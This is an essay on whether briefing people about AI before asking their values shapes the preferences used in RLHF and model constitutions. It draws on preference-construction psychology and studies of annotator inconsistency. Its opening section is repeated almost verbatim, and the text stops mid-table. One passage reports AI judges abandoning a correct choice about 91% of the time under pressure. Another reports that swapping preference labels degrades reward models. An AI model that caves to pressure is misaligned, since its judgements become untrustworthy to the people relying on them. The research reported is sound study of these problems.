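# Does teaching people about AI before asking for their values create the values they report?

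## Why people are taught about AI before they are asked what it should do

Since 2023 several companies that build AI systems have asked ordinary people how those systems should behave, and public bodies have begun to do the same. The questions include whether a chatbot should give medical advice, and how much, and what it should tell someone about a vaccine when doctors disagree. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, met over three weekends to consider how local government should use AI, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Some exercises end in recommendations like these, while others help shape the rules that developers write for their models or the data they train them on.

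Few people arrive with settled views on what AI should do, so organisers often teach them about it first. A familiarization session is any teaching about AI that participants receive before the organisers record their preferences, such as a briefing, a video, a panel of experts or a demonstration. The designer is whoever chooses the participants, the teaching, the questions and the method of counting, usually a small team. The team collects stated preferences, meaning what people say they want when asked, as opposed to what their choices show.

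### One exercise in five steps

The designer recruits people, teaches them, asks them questions and combines their answers. Somebody then changes the model or its rules. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) ran most of these steps with members of the US public in about two weeks. They were one of ten teams that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, funded to test democratic methods. They covered three topics. The process for medical advice cost $12,000 and involved 1,500 people in three online text dialogues, the first two with 250 people each and the last with 1,000.

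The team wanted the policy to represent the US public, so they recruited on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They balanced the sample against the census with mixed success. For example, 7% of participants were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population. Participants were also more excited and less worried about the future of AI than Americans in general. This difference probably matters more here, because some teams in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a review of the ten projects, report that people recruited online leaned optimistic about AI, and that the optimists were more supportive of how models behave. Designers can also seek out particular groups, as Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) did in *STELA*, a Google DeepMind project that held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States.

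The teaching came near the start of each dialogue, after some demographic questions and an introduction. It covered AI assistants in general, then AI assistants and medical advice. Everyone received the same material, whatever they already knew. Konya and colleagues list how to educate participants among the facilitators' decisions that have "significant impacts" on the result. The 1,000 people who voted on the final policy had also just been through the teaching, so the vote measures support among people the team had briefed.

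Participants then answered open prompts in their own words, voted on whether they agreed with other people's answers, and picked the better of two answers. With hundreds of participants, nobody could read every answer, so a statistical model estimated how each person would have voted on the ones they hadn't seen. The facilitators wrote the prompts, so they decided which aspects of medical advice people would think about.

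To combine the answers, the team calculated what percentage of each demographic group agreed with each answer and used the lowest percentage as the answer's score. Suppose 85% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans agree with answer A, while 65% and 62% agree with answer B. A scores 50 and B scores 62, so B ranks higher, even though A has more supporters overall if the two groups are the same size. The language model GPT-4 then turned the top-ranked answers into policy clauses, typically 30 to 40, and the facilitators kept between 7 and 15.

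Experts, whom the facilitators found through their personal networks, revised the draft. One clause mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them. A doctor suggested ranking sources, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and doctors' own opinions at the bottom, and this was added to the policy. In the final vote, 64% of participants supported the ranking. The policy as a whole had 75% support, and at least 70% in every demographic group the team measured. That is high support for a divided country, but participants were voting on a text that facilitators and experts had already shaped.

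Konya and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and it ended with draft guidelines. OpenAI took the fifth step itself two years later. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. Researchers compared the rankings with the company's existing rules and drafted changes where the two conflicted. Internal reviewers adopted some changes, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback and that it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

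### How an answer reaches a model

People's answers shape a model's behaviour in two main ways, the first of which is through ratings. Annotators, people who rate or compare model outputs for training, look at several responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts how much annotators would like it. In a common version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that an annotator would choose one response over the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of one point means about a 73% chance for the higher-scoring response. The developer then adjusts the chatbot over many rounds of training so that its responses earn higher scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026)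 counts it, along with a variant in which an AI system does the rating, among the dominant techniques for aligning a model's behaviour with human values.

The reward model isn't given annotators' reasons, so someone who misread a response affects the scores as much as someone who understood it. Developers also decide what annotators are told to look for. *Desired behaviors*, a study of how machine-learning researchers handle ethics, traces the widely used criteria "helpful, honest, and harmless" to a 2021 paper by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. The Anthropic researchers chose these words partly because they were simple and memorable.

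The other way to shape a model's behaviour is with a constitution, a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or guide the model. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the model criticises and revises its own responses during training in light of the principles, which reduces the reliance on human ratings. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list that drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version is longer and includes reasons for the behaviour it prescribes. The public can also supply the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 American adults propose and vote on statements, built a constitution from the most widely accepted ones, and trained a model on it.

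OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The October 2026 edition groups its guidance under five values. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains its models to follow the document and tests them against it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one input among several, and many people consider a participant's answer before it becomes a rule.

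The two routes can also be combined. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had participants rate written criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10 and add criteria of their own. They then turned the rated criteria into a score for any response a model might give, something like a reward model that a person can read. They acknowledge that other prompts, other participants or another way of adding up the ratings would have produced different criteria and scores.

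### The designer's dilemma

A full familiarization session has three parts: participants read or watch briefing material, which usually sets out some options and the arguments for and against each; they question experts; and they discuss the issues in small groups. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents where 503 people from the United States and India did all three, using briefing material that outside organisations had checked for balance. Many sessions include much less, sometimes only a page of text before the first question.

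The organisers argue for teaching because technology has developed faster than public understanding of it. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, promises companies considered feedback instead of "a knee-jerk reaction". *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument more precisely, using a hypothetical person, Alice, who compares chatbot responses to a user in a health crisis. Alice wants the user to survive and prefers whichever response she thinks will help most, but she has no medical training and may well choose the worse one. If she does, a model trained on her choice learns her medical mistake instead of what she wanted. Two people who both want the user to live can also appear to disagree about values when they only disagree about what works.

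Teaching Alice some medicine is one remedy. Konya and colleagues tried another, asking the public only about goals and letting mental health experts write the rules for reaching them. Support for the goals was between 96% and 98%, compared with 76% for a mental health policy from the earlier process. The researchers suspect that separating goals from predictions removed false disagreements. But they also grant that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies, so I would be wary of taking the gap as evidence that the new process captured the public's views better.

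## Why people are taught about AI before they are asked what it should do

Since 2023, several companies that build AI systems have asked ordinary people how those systems should behave, and public bodies have begun to do the same. The questions are practical, such as how much medical advice a chatbot should give, if any, and what it should tell someone about a vaccine when doctors disagree. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, worked over three weekends on how local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Some exercises end in recommendations like these, while others contribute to the rules that developers write for their models or the data they train them on.

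Few people arrive with settled views on what AI should do, so organisers often teach them about it first. A familiarization session is any teaching about AI that participants receive before the organisers record their preferences, such as a briefing, a video, a panel of experts or a demonstration. The designer is whoever chooses the participants, the teaching, the questions and the method of counting, and is usually a small team. The team collects stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked, as opposed to what their choices show.

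### One exercise in five steps

The designer recruits people, teaches them, asks them questions and combines the answers, and then somebody changes the model or its rules. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) completed most of these steps with members of the US public in about two weeks. They were one of ten teams that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, funded to try out democratic methods. They ran the process on three topics. The run on medical advice cost $12,000 and involved 1,500 people in three online text dialogues, the first two with 250 people each and the last with 1,000.

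The team wanted the policy to represent the US public, so they recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They balanced the sample against the census with mixed success; 7% of participants were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population. The participants were also more excited and less worried about the future of AI than Americans in general. This difference in attitudes probably matters more here. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a review of the program's ten projects, says some teams reported that people recruited online leaned optimistic about AI, and that the optimists were more supportive of how models behave. Designers can also seek out particular groups. In *STELA* (2024), a Google DeepMind project, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States.

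The teaching came near the start of each dialogue, after some demographic questions and an introduction. It covered AI assistants in general and then AI assistants and medical advice. Everyone received the same material, regardless of how much they already knew. Konya and colleagues list how to educate participants among the facilitators' decisions that have "significant impacts". The 1,000 people who voted on the final policy had also just received the teaching, so the vote measures support among people the team had briefed.

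Participants then answered open prompts in their own words, voted on whether they agreed with other people's answers, and picked the better of two answers. With hundreds of participants, nobody could read every answer, so a statistical model estimated how each person would have voted on the ones they didn't see. By writing the prompts, the facilitators decided which aspects of medical advice people would think about.

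To combine the answers, the team scored each one by the percentage of people who agreed with it in the demographic group where agreement was lowest. Suppose 85% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans agree with answer A, while 65% and 62% agree with answer B. A scores 50 and B scores 62, so B ranks higher, even though A has more supporters overall if the two groups are the same size. The language model GPT-4 then turned the top-ranked answers into policy clauses, typically 30 to 40, and the facilitators kept between 7 and 15.

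Experts found through the facilitators' personal networks revised the draft. One clause mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them. Doctors who read it suggested a ranking, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and doctors' own opinions at the bottom, and this was added to the policy. In the final vote, 64% of participants supported the ranking. The policy as a whole had 75% support, and at least 70% in every demographic group that the team measured. That is high support for a divided country, but participants were voting on a text that facilitators and experts had already shaped.

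Konya and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and it ended with draft guidelines. OpenAI took the fifth step itself two years later. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. Researchers compared the rankings with the company's existing rules and drafted changes where the two differed. Internal reviewers adopted some changes, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback and that it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

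### How an answer reaches a model

People's answers shape a model's behaviour by two main routes, and the first is through ratings. People called annotators compare several of a chatbot's responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response by how much annotators are predicted to like it. In a common version, the gap between two scores gives the probability that an annotator would choose one response over the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot over many rounds to produce responses that score higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) counts it among the dominant techniques for aligning models with human values, along with a variant in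 which an AI system does the rating.

The reward model has no access to an annotator's reasons, so someone who misread a response affects the scores as much as someone who understood it. Developers also decide, through guidance, what annotators should look for. *Desired behaviors*, a study of how machine-learning researchers handle ethics, traces the widely used criteria "helpful, honest, and harmless" to a 2021 paper from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's researchers chose these three words partly because they were simple and memorable.

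The other route is a constitution, a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or guide a model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, explains that during training the model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own responses, so that less depends on human ratings. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list that drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version also gives reasons for the behaviour it sets out. The public can also supply the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 American adults propose and vote on statements, built a constitution from the most widely accepted ones, and trained a model on it.

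OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The October 2026 edition groups its guidance under five values. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains its models to follow the document and tests them against it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one input among several, which means that many people handle a participant's answer before it becomes a rule.

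*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) combines the two routes. Participants rated written criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and added criteria of their own. The team combined these into a way to score any response a model might give, something like a reward model that a person can read. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts, other participants or another way of adding up the ratings would have produced different criteria and scores.

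### The designer's dilemma

In a full familiarization session, participants read or watch briefing material, which usually sets out options and their trade-offs, then question experts and discuss the issue. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents in which 503 people from the United States and India received briefing material that outside organisations had checked for balance, questioned experts and discussed the issues in small groups. Other sessions are more limited, such as the medical advice exercise, in which participants had no contact with experts or one another except through text on a screen.

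The organisers' case for teaching is that technology has advanced faster than public understanding. *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, promises that companies will get considered feedback instead of "a knee-jerk reaction". *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument more precise with a hypothetical example, in which Alice compares chatbot responses to a user in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive and prefers the response she thinks will help most, but she has no medical training and may well choose the worse one. A model trained on her choice learns her medical mistake instead of her wish for the user to survive. Two people who both want the user to live can also seem to disagree about values when they only disagree about what works.

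Teaching Alice some medicine is one remedy. *Chain of Alignment* tried another by asking the public only about goals and letting mental health experts write the rules for reaching them. Support for the goals was between 96% and 98%, compared with 76% for a mental health policy from the earlier process. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating goals from predictions removed false disagreements. They also acknowledge that people agree on objectives more easily than on policies, which may account for much of the gap. Experts still shaped the goals, spending two hours reworking them before the public voted.

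People who are taught about AI before being asked for their values may simply repeat what they were taught. In *CALMA* (2025), a pilot study, participants wrote labels that were supposed to bring out what they value. Their first labels, such as "summary", "introduction" and "conclusion", revealed nothing about their values. As the researchers updated the training, the labels became more nuanced and began to name values. The training may have helped participants express what they already cared about, or it may have shown them what sort of label the researchers were hoping for.

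Anyone designing a process to ask the public what AI should do must choose between asking people who may not understand the question and teaching them first, which may influence their answers. OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI*, lists both "insufficiently informed participants" and "manipulation by special interest groups" among the things that can undermine a democratic process. Teaching reduces the first risk but can increase the second, especially when the teacher is a company with a product to sell.

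### Three readings of a changed answer

People often answer differently after a session than before it. Konya and colleagues asked participants before and after a dialogue whether the public has useful insights for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions, and the share who said yes rose every time. Deliberation at Scale, another of OpenAI's ten teams, found much the same. Konya and colleagues treat the rise as basic evidence that participants had deliberated, since people who deliberate update their views.

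Imagine asking 100 participants whether the public has anything to teach an AI company, and 50 say yes before the dialogue and 65 after. Some of the 15 who switched may have corrected a mistake: they expected other people's answers to be foolish, then read them and found them sensible. Others may never have considered the question, so they guessed at first and formed an opinion during the dialogue. Or the session may have planted the view. Organisers who believe in public input invited these people, explained the exercise, encouraged them to take it seriously, and then asked, more or less, whether such exercises are worth doing. A preference planted this way is manufactured, meaning that it comes from the designer's choices and not from reasons the person would accept on reflection.

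How the teaching session affected people's answers matters a great deal to anyone who uses those answers to write rules. If the session corrected a mistake, the later answer better reflects what the person wanted all along. If it gave people their first opinion, there is no earlier view to compare it with, and a different session might have led them to a different opinion. If it planted the view, the developer is mistaking its own opinion for the public's.

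A rise from 50 to 65 fits all three accounts, so the figures cannot show which is correct. Konya and colleagues report no control group of comparable people who answer the same questions at the same times without the teaching. A control group would have shown how much of any rise would have happened anyway, which matters because, according to OpenAI, many of the ten teams found that opinions changed frequently, even from day to day. But it would not have shown why the teaching changed people's answers. If the session changed 15 people's answers, five might have corrected a mistake, five formed a first opinion and five picked up the organisers' view.

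## How people form a preference while answering a question

Whether a session corrected a view, supplied one or planted one depends on what participants thought before it began. Psychologists, including Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, have found that people often form a preference while answering a question, from whatever considerations are then in mind. They call this a constructed preference. Researchers who study values had long assumed that people already had a view to report. *Knowing What You Want*, a 1980 chapter by the same three psychologists, calls it an "article of faith" that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questions bring them out. If that were so, a survey would simply measure opinions people already had.

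### Two bets and two answers

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students about pairs of imaginary bets. One pair was:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

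The safe bet is worth $3.95 on average (0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1) and the long shot $3.94 (0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2). The students first picked the bet they would rather play in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. Yet 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

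Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To set a price, people start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. This is an anchoring effect, in which a number seen beforehand influences a later judgement. The safe bet's $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but the long shot's $16 needs a lot, and people stop too soon. The students' prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while their prices for the safe bets averaged 7 cents less. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting number and pay more attention to their chances of winning.

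Carelessness alone doesn't explain the students' answers. Suppose a share p of them truly prefer the safe bet, and everyone makes occasional mistakes, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The mix of answers would then require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. Even the nearest possible case, p = 0.5, would require equal numbers of reversals in each direction, whereas 42.5% of responses combined choosing the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1% did the reverse.

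People also reversed their preferences when they played for real money. Fourteen students answered each question three times, hearing their earlier answers before the last round, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. Eleven still reversed at least sometimes. In a later replication, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

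In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose a safe bet, with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, over a long shot with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. He made this choice three times, but he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points and the safe bet at 400 every time. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he says he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would then be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

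Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to talk 11 of the roulette players out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing how their reversals could lose them points, and two refused. The nine who changed became more consistent, but their new answers weren't necessarily what they had wanted all along, because a player could become consistent by changing either the choice or the price, and consistency doesn't show which was right.

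### How people put an answer together

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the research that followed. He thinks people often form a preference only when they are asked for it. He compares such preferences to the pitches in a joke borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, in which a baseball umpire says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

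Slovic draws on the researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who describe an "adaptive decision maker" with several methods of reaching an answer. A person might start from a number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, or ignore whatever the options have in common. They might also disregard small differences, or think of an extra consideration that favours one option and makes the decision easier. Which method they use depends on how complicated the question is, how much time they have and what form the answer must take.

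The form in which people answer a question can greatly affect the preference they report. In an experiment on road safety, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The researchers argued that people who choose look for a good reason, and saving lives is a very good one, while people who fill in a number have to trade lives against money. In a similar experiment, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

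Exercises on AI also differ in how people give their answers. Konya and colleagues had people choose between two answers, while Hitzig and colleagues collected ratings. If the road safety result carries over, the same public could appear to care more about safety in the first exercise than in the second, even if its values were the same in both.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) concluded that people who design surveys on unfamiliar matters should think of themselves as architects helping to build a defensible value, rather than archaeologists uncovering one. Simon et al. (2008) use the same image, and note that people also change their preferences while deciding. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work Slovic discusses, saw that this creates a difficulty for doctors, because a doctor who explains the treatments helps to construct the preference on which the patient's consent rests.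 MacLean wanted doctors to do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but offered no simple rules for it. Someone who briefs the public on AI before asking for its views is in much the same position.

### Which questions people can already answer

People have to construct more of their answer to some questions than to others. In 1991 Fischhoff described a range of views about what people bring to a question. At one end is the view that people have articulated values, meaning they already know what they want and only have to report it. At the other is the view that people have only basic values, a few general commitments such as honesty or the safety of children, and must derive an answer to anything more specific. People are more likely to have an articulated value when the issue is familiar, when they have heard others discuss it, and when its consequences are few and certain.

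Questions about new technology usually fail these tests. One example is whether an AI agent should be allowed to spend a user's money without asking if a bargain is about to expire. Most people have never faced this situation or heard anyone argue about it, and they don't know how often such an agent would make mistakes. They also value both convenience and control, which conflict here. But someone who asks a chatbot about their health every week may have a firm view on how it should break bad news.

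Other answers have no opinion behind them. In their paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many people might as well have answered at random. Researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion on the question a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

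John Zaller, another political scientist, explained unstable answers differently in 1992. He thought that people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from the ones that happen to be in mind. For example, a woman might have ten considerations about chatbots giving medical advice, six in favour and four against, and go with the majority of whichever three come to mind. If the three are random, she has a 67% chance of supporting the idea. If a video about a misdiagnosis ensures that one particular objection is among the three, her chance of supporting it falls to 42%, even if she already knew everything in the video.

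Converse argued that a person whose answers keep changing may have no view to measure, while Zaller argued that she has many considerations in mind but reports only a sample of them. If Zaller is right, a teaching session that brings all her considerations to mind would give a better picture of her views than a quick survey, but a session that dwells on two or three would give a worse one.

### Practice might uncover what people want

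Economists were reluctant to accept preference reversals because their theories assume that people's preferences don't depend on how someone asks about them. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments they described as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They tested 13 possible objections, including that students behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment, but the reversals remained when economists ran it.

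In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but keeps it because no alternative accomplishes as much. His *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) sets out the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. On this view, the students in the betting experiments were beginners, and their early answers reveal little about what they would want with more experience. This is plausible in everyday life too, since someone may like the idea of a chatbot that remembers everything and discover after a week that they hate it.

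The best evidence for Plott's side, which Slovic also reports, comes from experiments in 1990 and 1994 that finally eliminated the reversals. Participants traded in markets where they repeated their decisions, saw the results and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people can be consistent in many ways, and the penalties gave them a strong reason to settle on one, whether or not it matched a preference they already had.

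Familiarization sessions also offer little of the feedback that Plott's hypothesis requires. A trader who misjudges a bet loses money and can do better next time, but a participant who votes on how a chatbot should discuss vaccines never finds out whether the rule worked, and may never use the chatbot. More briefing material doesn't provide that feedback. Letting people use a system for a few weeks, with the rule switched on and then off, would provide more of it.

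### What each theory predicts

The theories make different predictions about people who have been through a session:

| Observation | They still have no opinion | They constructed one | They discovered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups attend sessions by different competent designers | Answers vary at random in both groups | The groups give different answers | The groups give similar answers |
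| The same people answer again weeks later | Answers change without a pattern | Answers drift as the teaching fades | Answers stay the same |
| People choose between two options, then rate each | The two often disagree, in no particular direction | The two disagree in a predictable direction | The two agree more with practice |

The comparison between sessions prepared by different designers is probably the most informative. If designers randomly assign people to two such sessions and the groups give different answers, the gap indicates designer influence, which is the part of an answer that would have differed if another competent designer had prepared the session. Similar answers are harder to interpret because both designers may have left out the same argument.

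An answer that stays the same for weeks is weaker evidence that people discovered a preference they already had. They may remember what they said and repeat it, and someone who constructed a preference carefully may remember the reasons and construct the same one again. Each theory could also be right about different people. Some may arrive with firm views on AI companions, others may work out a view during the session, and a few may tick boxes without forming one.

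### What turns up in AI feedback data

Developers have begun to find the same problems in the ratings they use to train models. Ghafouri and colleagues sort these ratings into four types: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts (such as ratings from people who misread the response) and genuine preferences. They recommend treating each type differently. For example, they recommend that developers discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, but respond to constructed preferences by asking better questions. A constructed preference can still be useful. Someone who picks response A over response B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A that a developer can reasonably train on.

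Their most direct evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where the same person had rated an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

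These numbers don't measure how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also classified ratings as non-attitudes largely by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that every case of small talk fell into that category. Of the four cases about contested values, three were constructed and one was the unsettled preference, a type that the researchers think may become firmer with deliberation. That would support teaching people first, but it rests on a single case.

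In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme. They then divided it by the average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings. For example, if an annotator's privacy ratings have a variance of 300 and random sets of her ratings have an average variance of 600, her ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that her privacy ratings vary as much as a random selection of her ratings.

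This measure compares ratings of different prompts, so a sensible distinction can look like inconsistency. One PluriHarms prompt asks where the head of Goldman Sachs went to college, and another asks what personal details a named school records about its pupils. If both fall under privacy, an annotator who rates the first at 5 and the second at 60 looks less consistent than one who rates every privacy prompt at 95. Uniformly high ratings like these may explain part of the finding that more consistent annotators judged prompts more harmful, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign that unstable ratings tend to be more permissive.

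The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. To count flipped labels, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed 11. The researchers didn't test a random half, so some of the flips may come simply from asking different people. They also leave open whether filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model.

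Even a perfect measure of consistency would miss some problems, such as an annotator misunderstanding the question. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean comforting, when the developer meant informative, can still give the same rating every time.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their answer is switched. Fifty people on Prolific each picked the better AI response in 20 pairs. After half of the choices, a new page showed one response and asked why they had picked it. Four of these times, the page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants caught the swap in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

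Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, people noticed 13% of swaps between photographs of faces. In a study of moral and political attitudes, they noticed between 33% and 50%, which fits the idea that people hold some views more firmly than others.

Participants who missed a swap did not necessarily adopt the other answer. In 21% of cases, their reasons drew on the swapped text. One participant, for example, called an answer they had rejected "specific and accurate", though it contained factual errors. In 34.5%, the reasons matched the response the participant had chosen, so they may have been writing from memory without reading the page closely. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to trace to either response. The page also showed only one response, while annotation sites often keep both in view.

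Still, a fifth of cases is enough to matter when researchers ask participants to explain their answers after a session. A detailed explanation doesn't prove that the reasons in it produced the answer. Wu also cites experiments in which swapping people's choices influenced their later choices, and reversing their political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

Using AI judges instead of people doesn't remove the problem. Wu falsely told 15 language models, all older than the leading models of late 2026, that they had picked the response they had rejected. Nine accepted the claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But when Wu described the choice correctly and pressed the models to pick the other response, the typical model switched about 91% of the time.

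Wu then tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of them, and trained two reward models on the results. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the two responses' scores in the smaller model, and swapping 33% halved it in the larger one. When a gap shrinks from one point to half a point, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response falls from 73% to 62%.

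A developer could easily miss this because the usual check measures only how often the preferred response gets the higher score, not by how much. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered that rate by only 0.9 percentage points. With half of the labels swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 responses worked no better than picking at random.

These swaps were separate from the experiment with people, where the computer recorded each real choice before showing the wrong response. The 91% of swaps that people missed therefore doesn't estimate how many training labels are wrong. Wu's main tests also swapped labels at random, while a briefing may push many people in the same direction. In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the clearest comparisons left the reward model largely intact, but swapping them on the closest ones nearly destroyed its signal.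 A briefing probably changes answers most easily on close comparisons, so one that changes fairly few answers could still have a large effect on the model.

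## What facts, experts and discussion each do to an answer

A session can change people's answers by changing what they think is true or how much they care about it. Someone who worries less about chatbots after a briefing may have learned that they make fewer mistakes than she thought, or she may have come to care less about mistakes. A survey records the same answer in both cases.

### An answer as a sum

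Suppose people judge a proposal by its consequences. For each consequence they have a belief b, which is how likely they think it is, from 0 to 1, and a weight w, which is how good or bad it would be. They multiply the two and add up the results:

A = Σ w·b

People support the proposal if A is positive and oppose it if A is negative. For example, a man is asked whether an AI assistant should be able to read people's email to plan their day. He gives usefulness a weight of 5 and puts the chance that the assistant will be useful at 0.4. He gives a loss of privacy a weight of −4 and puts its chance at 0.6. His A is 5 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = −0.4, so he is narrowly against. The table shows how his answer changes if a session gives him new facts, makes privacy matter less to him, or does both.

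| | Usefulness | Privacy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | −4 × 0.6 = −2.4 | −0.4 |
| New facts | 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 | −4 × 0.5 = −2.0 | +1.5 |
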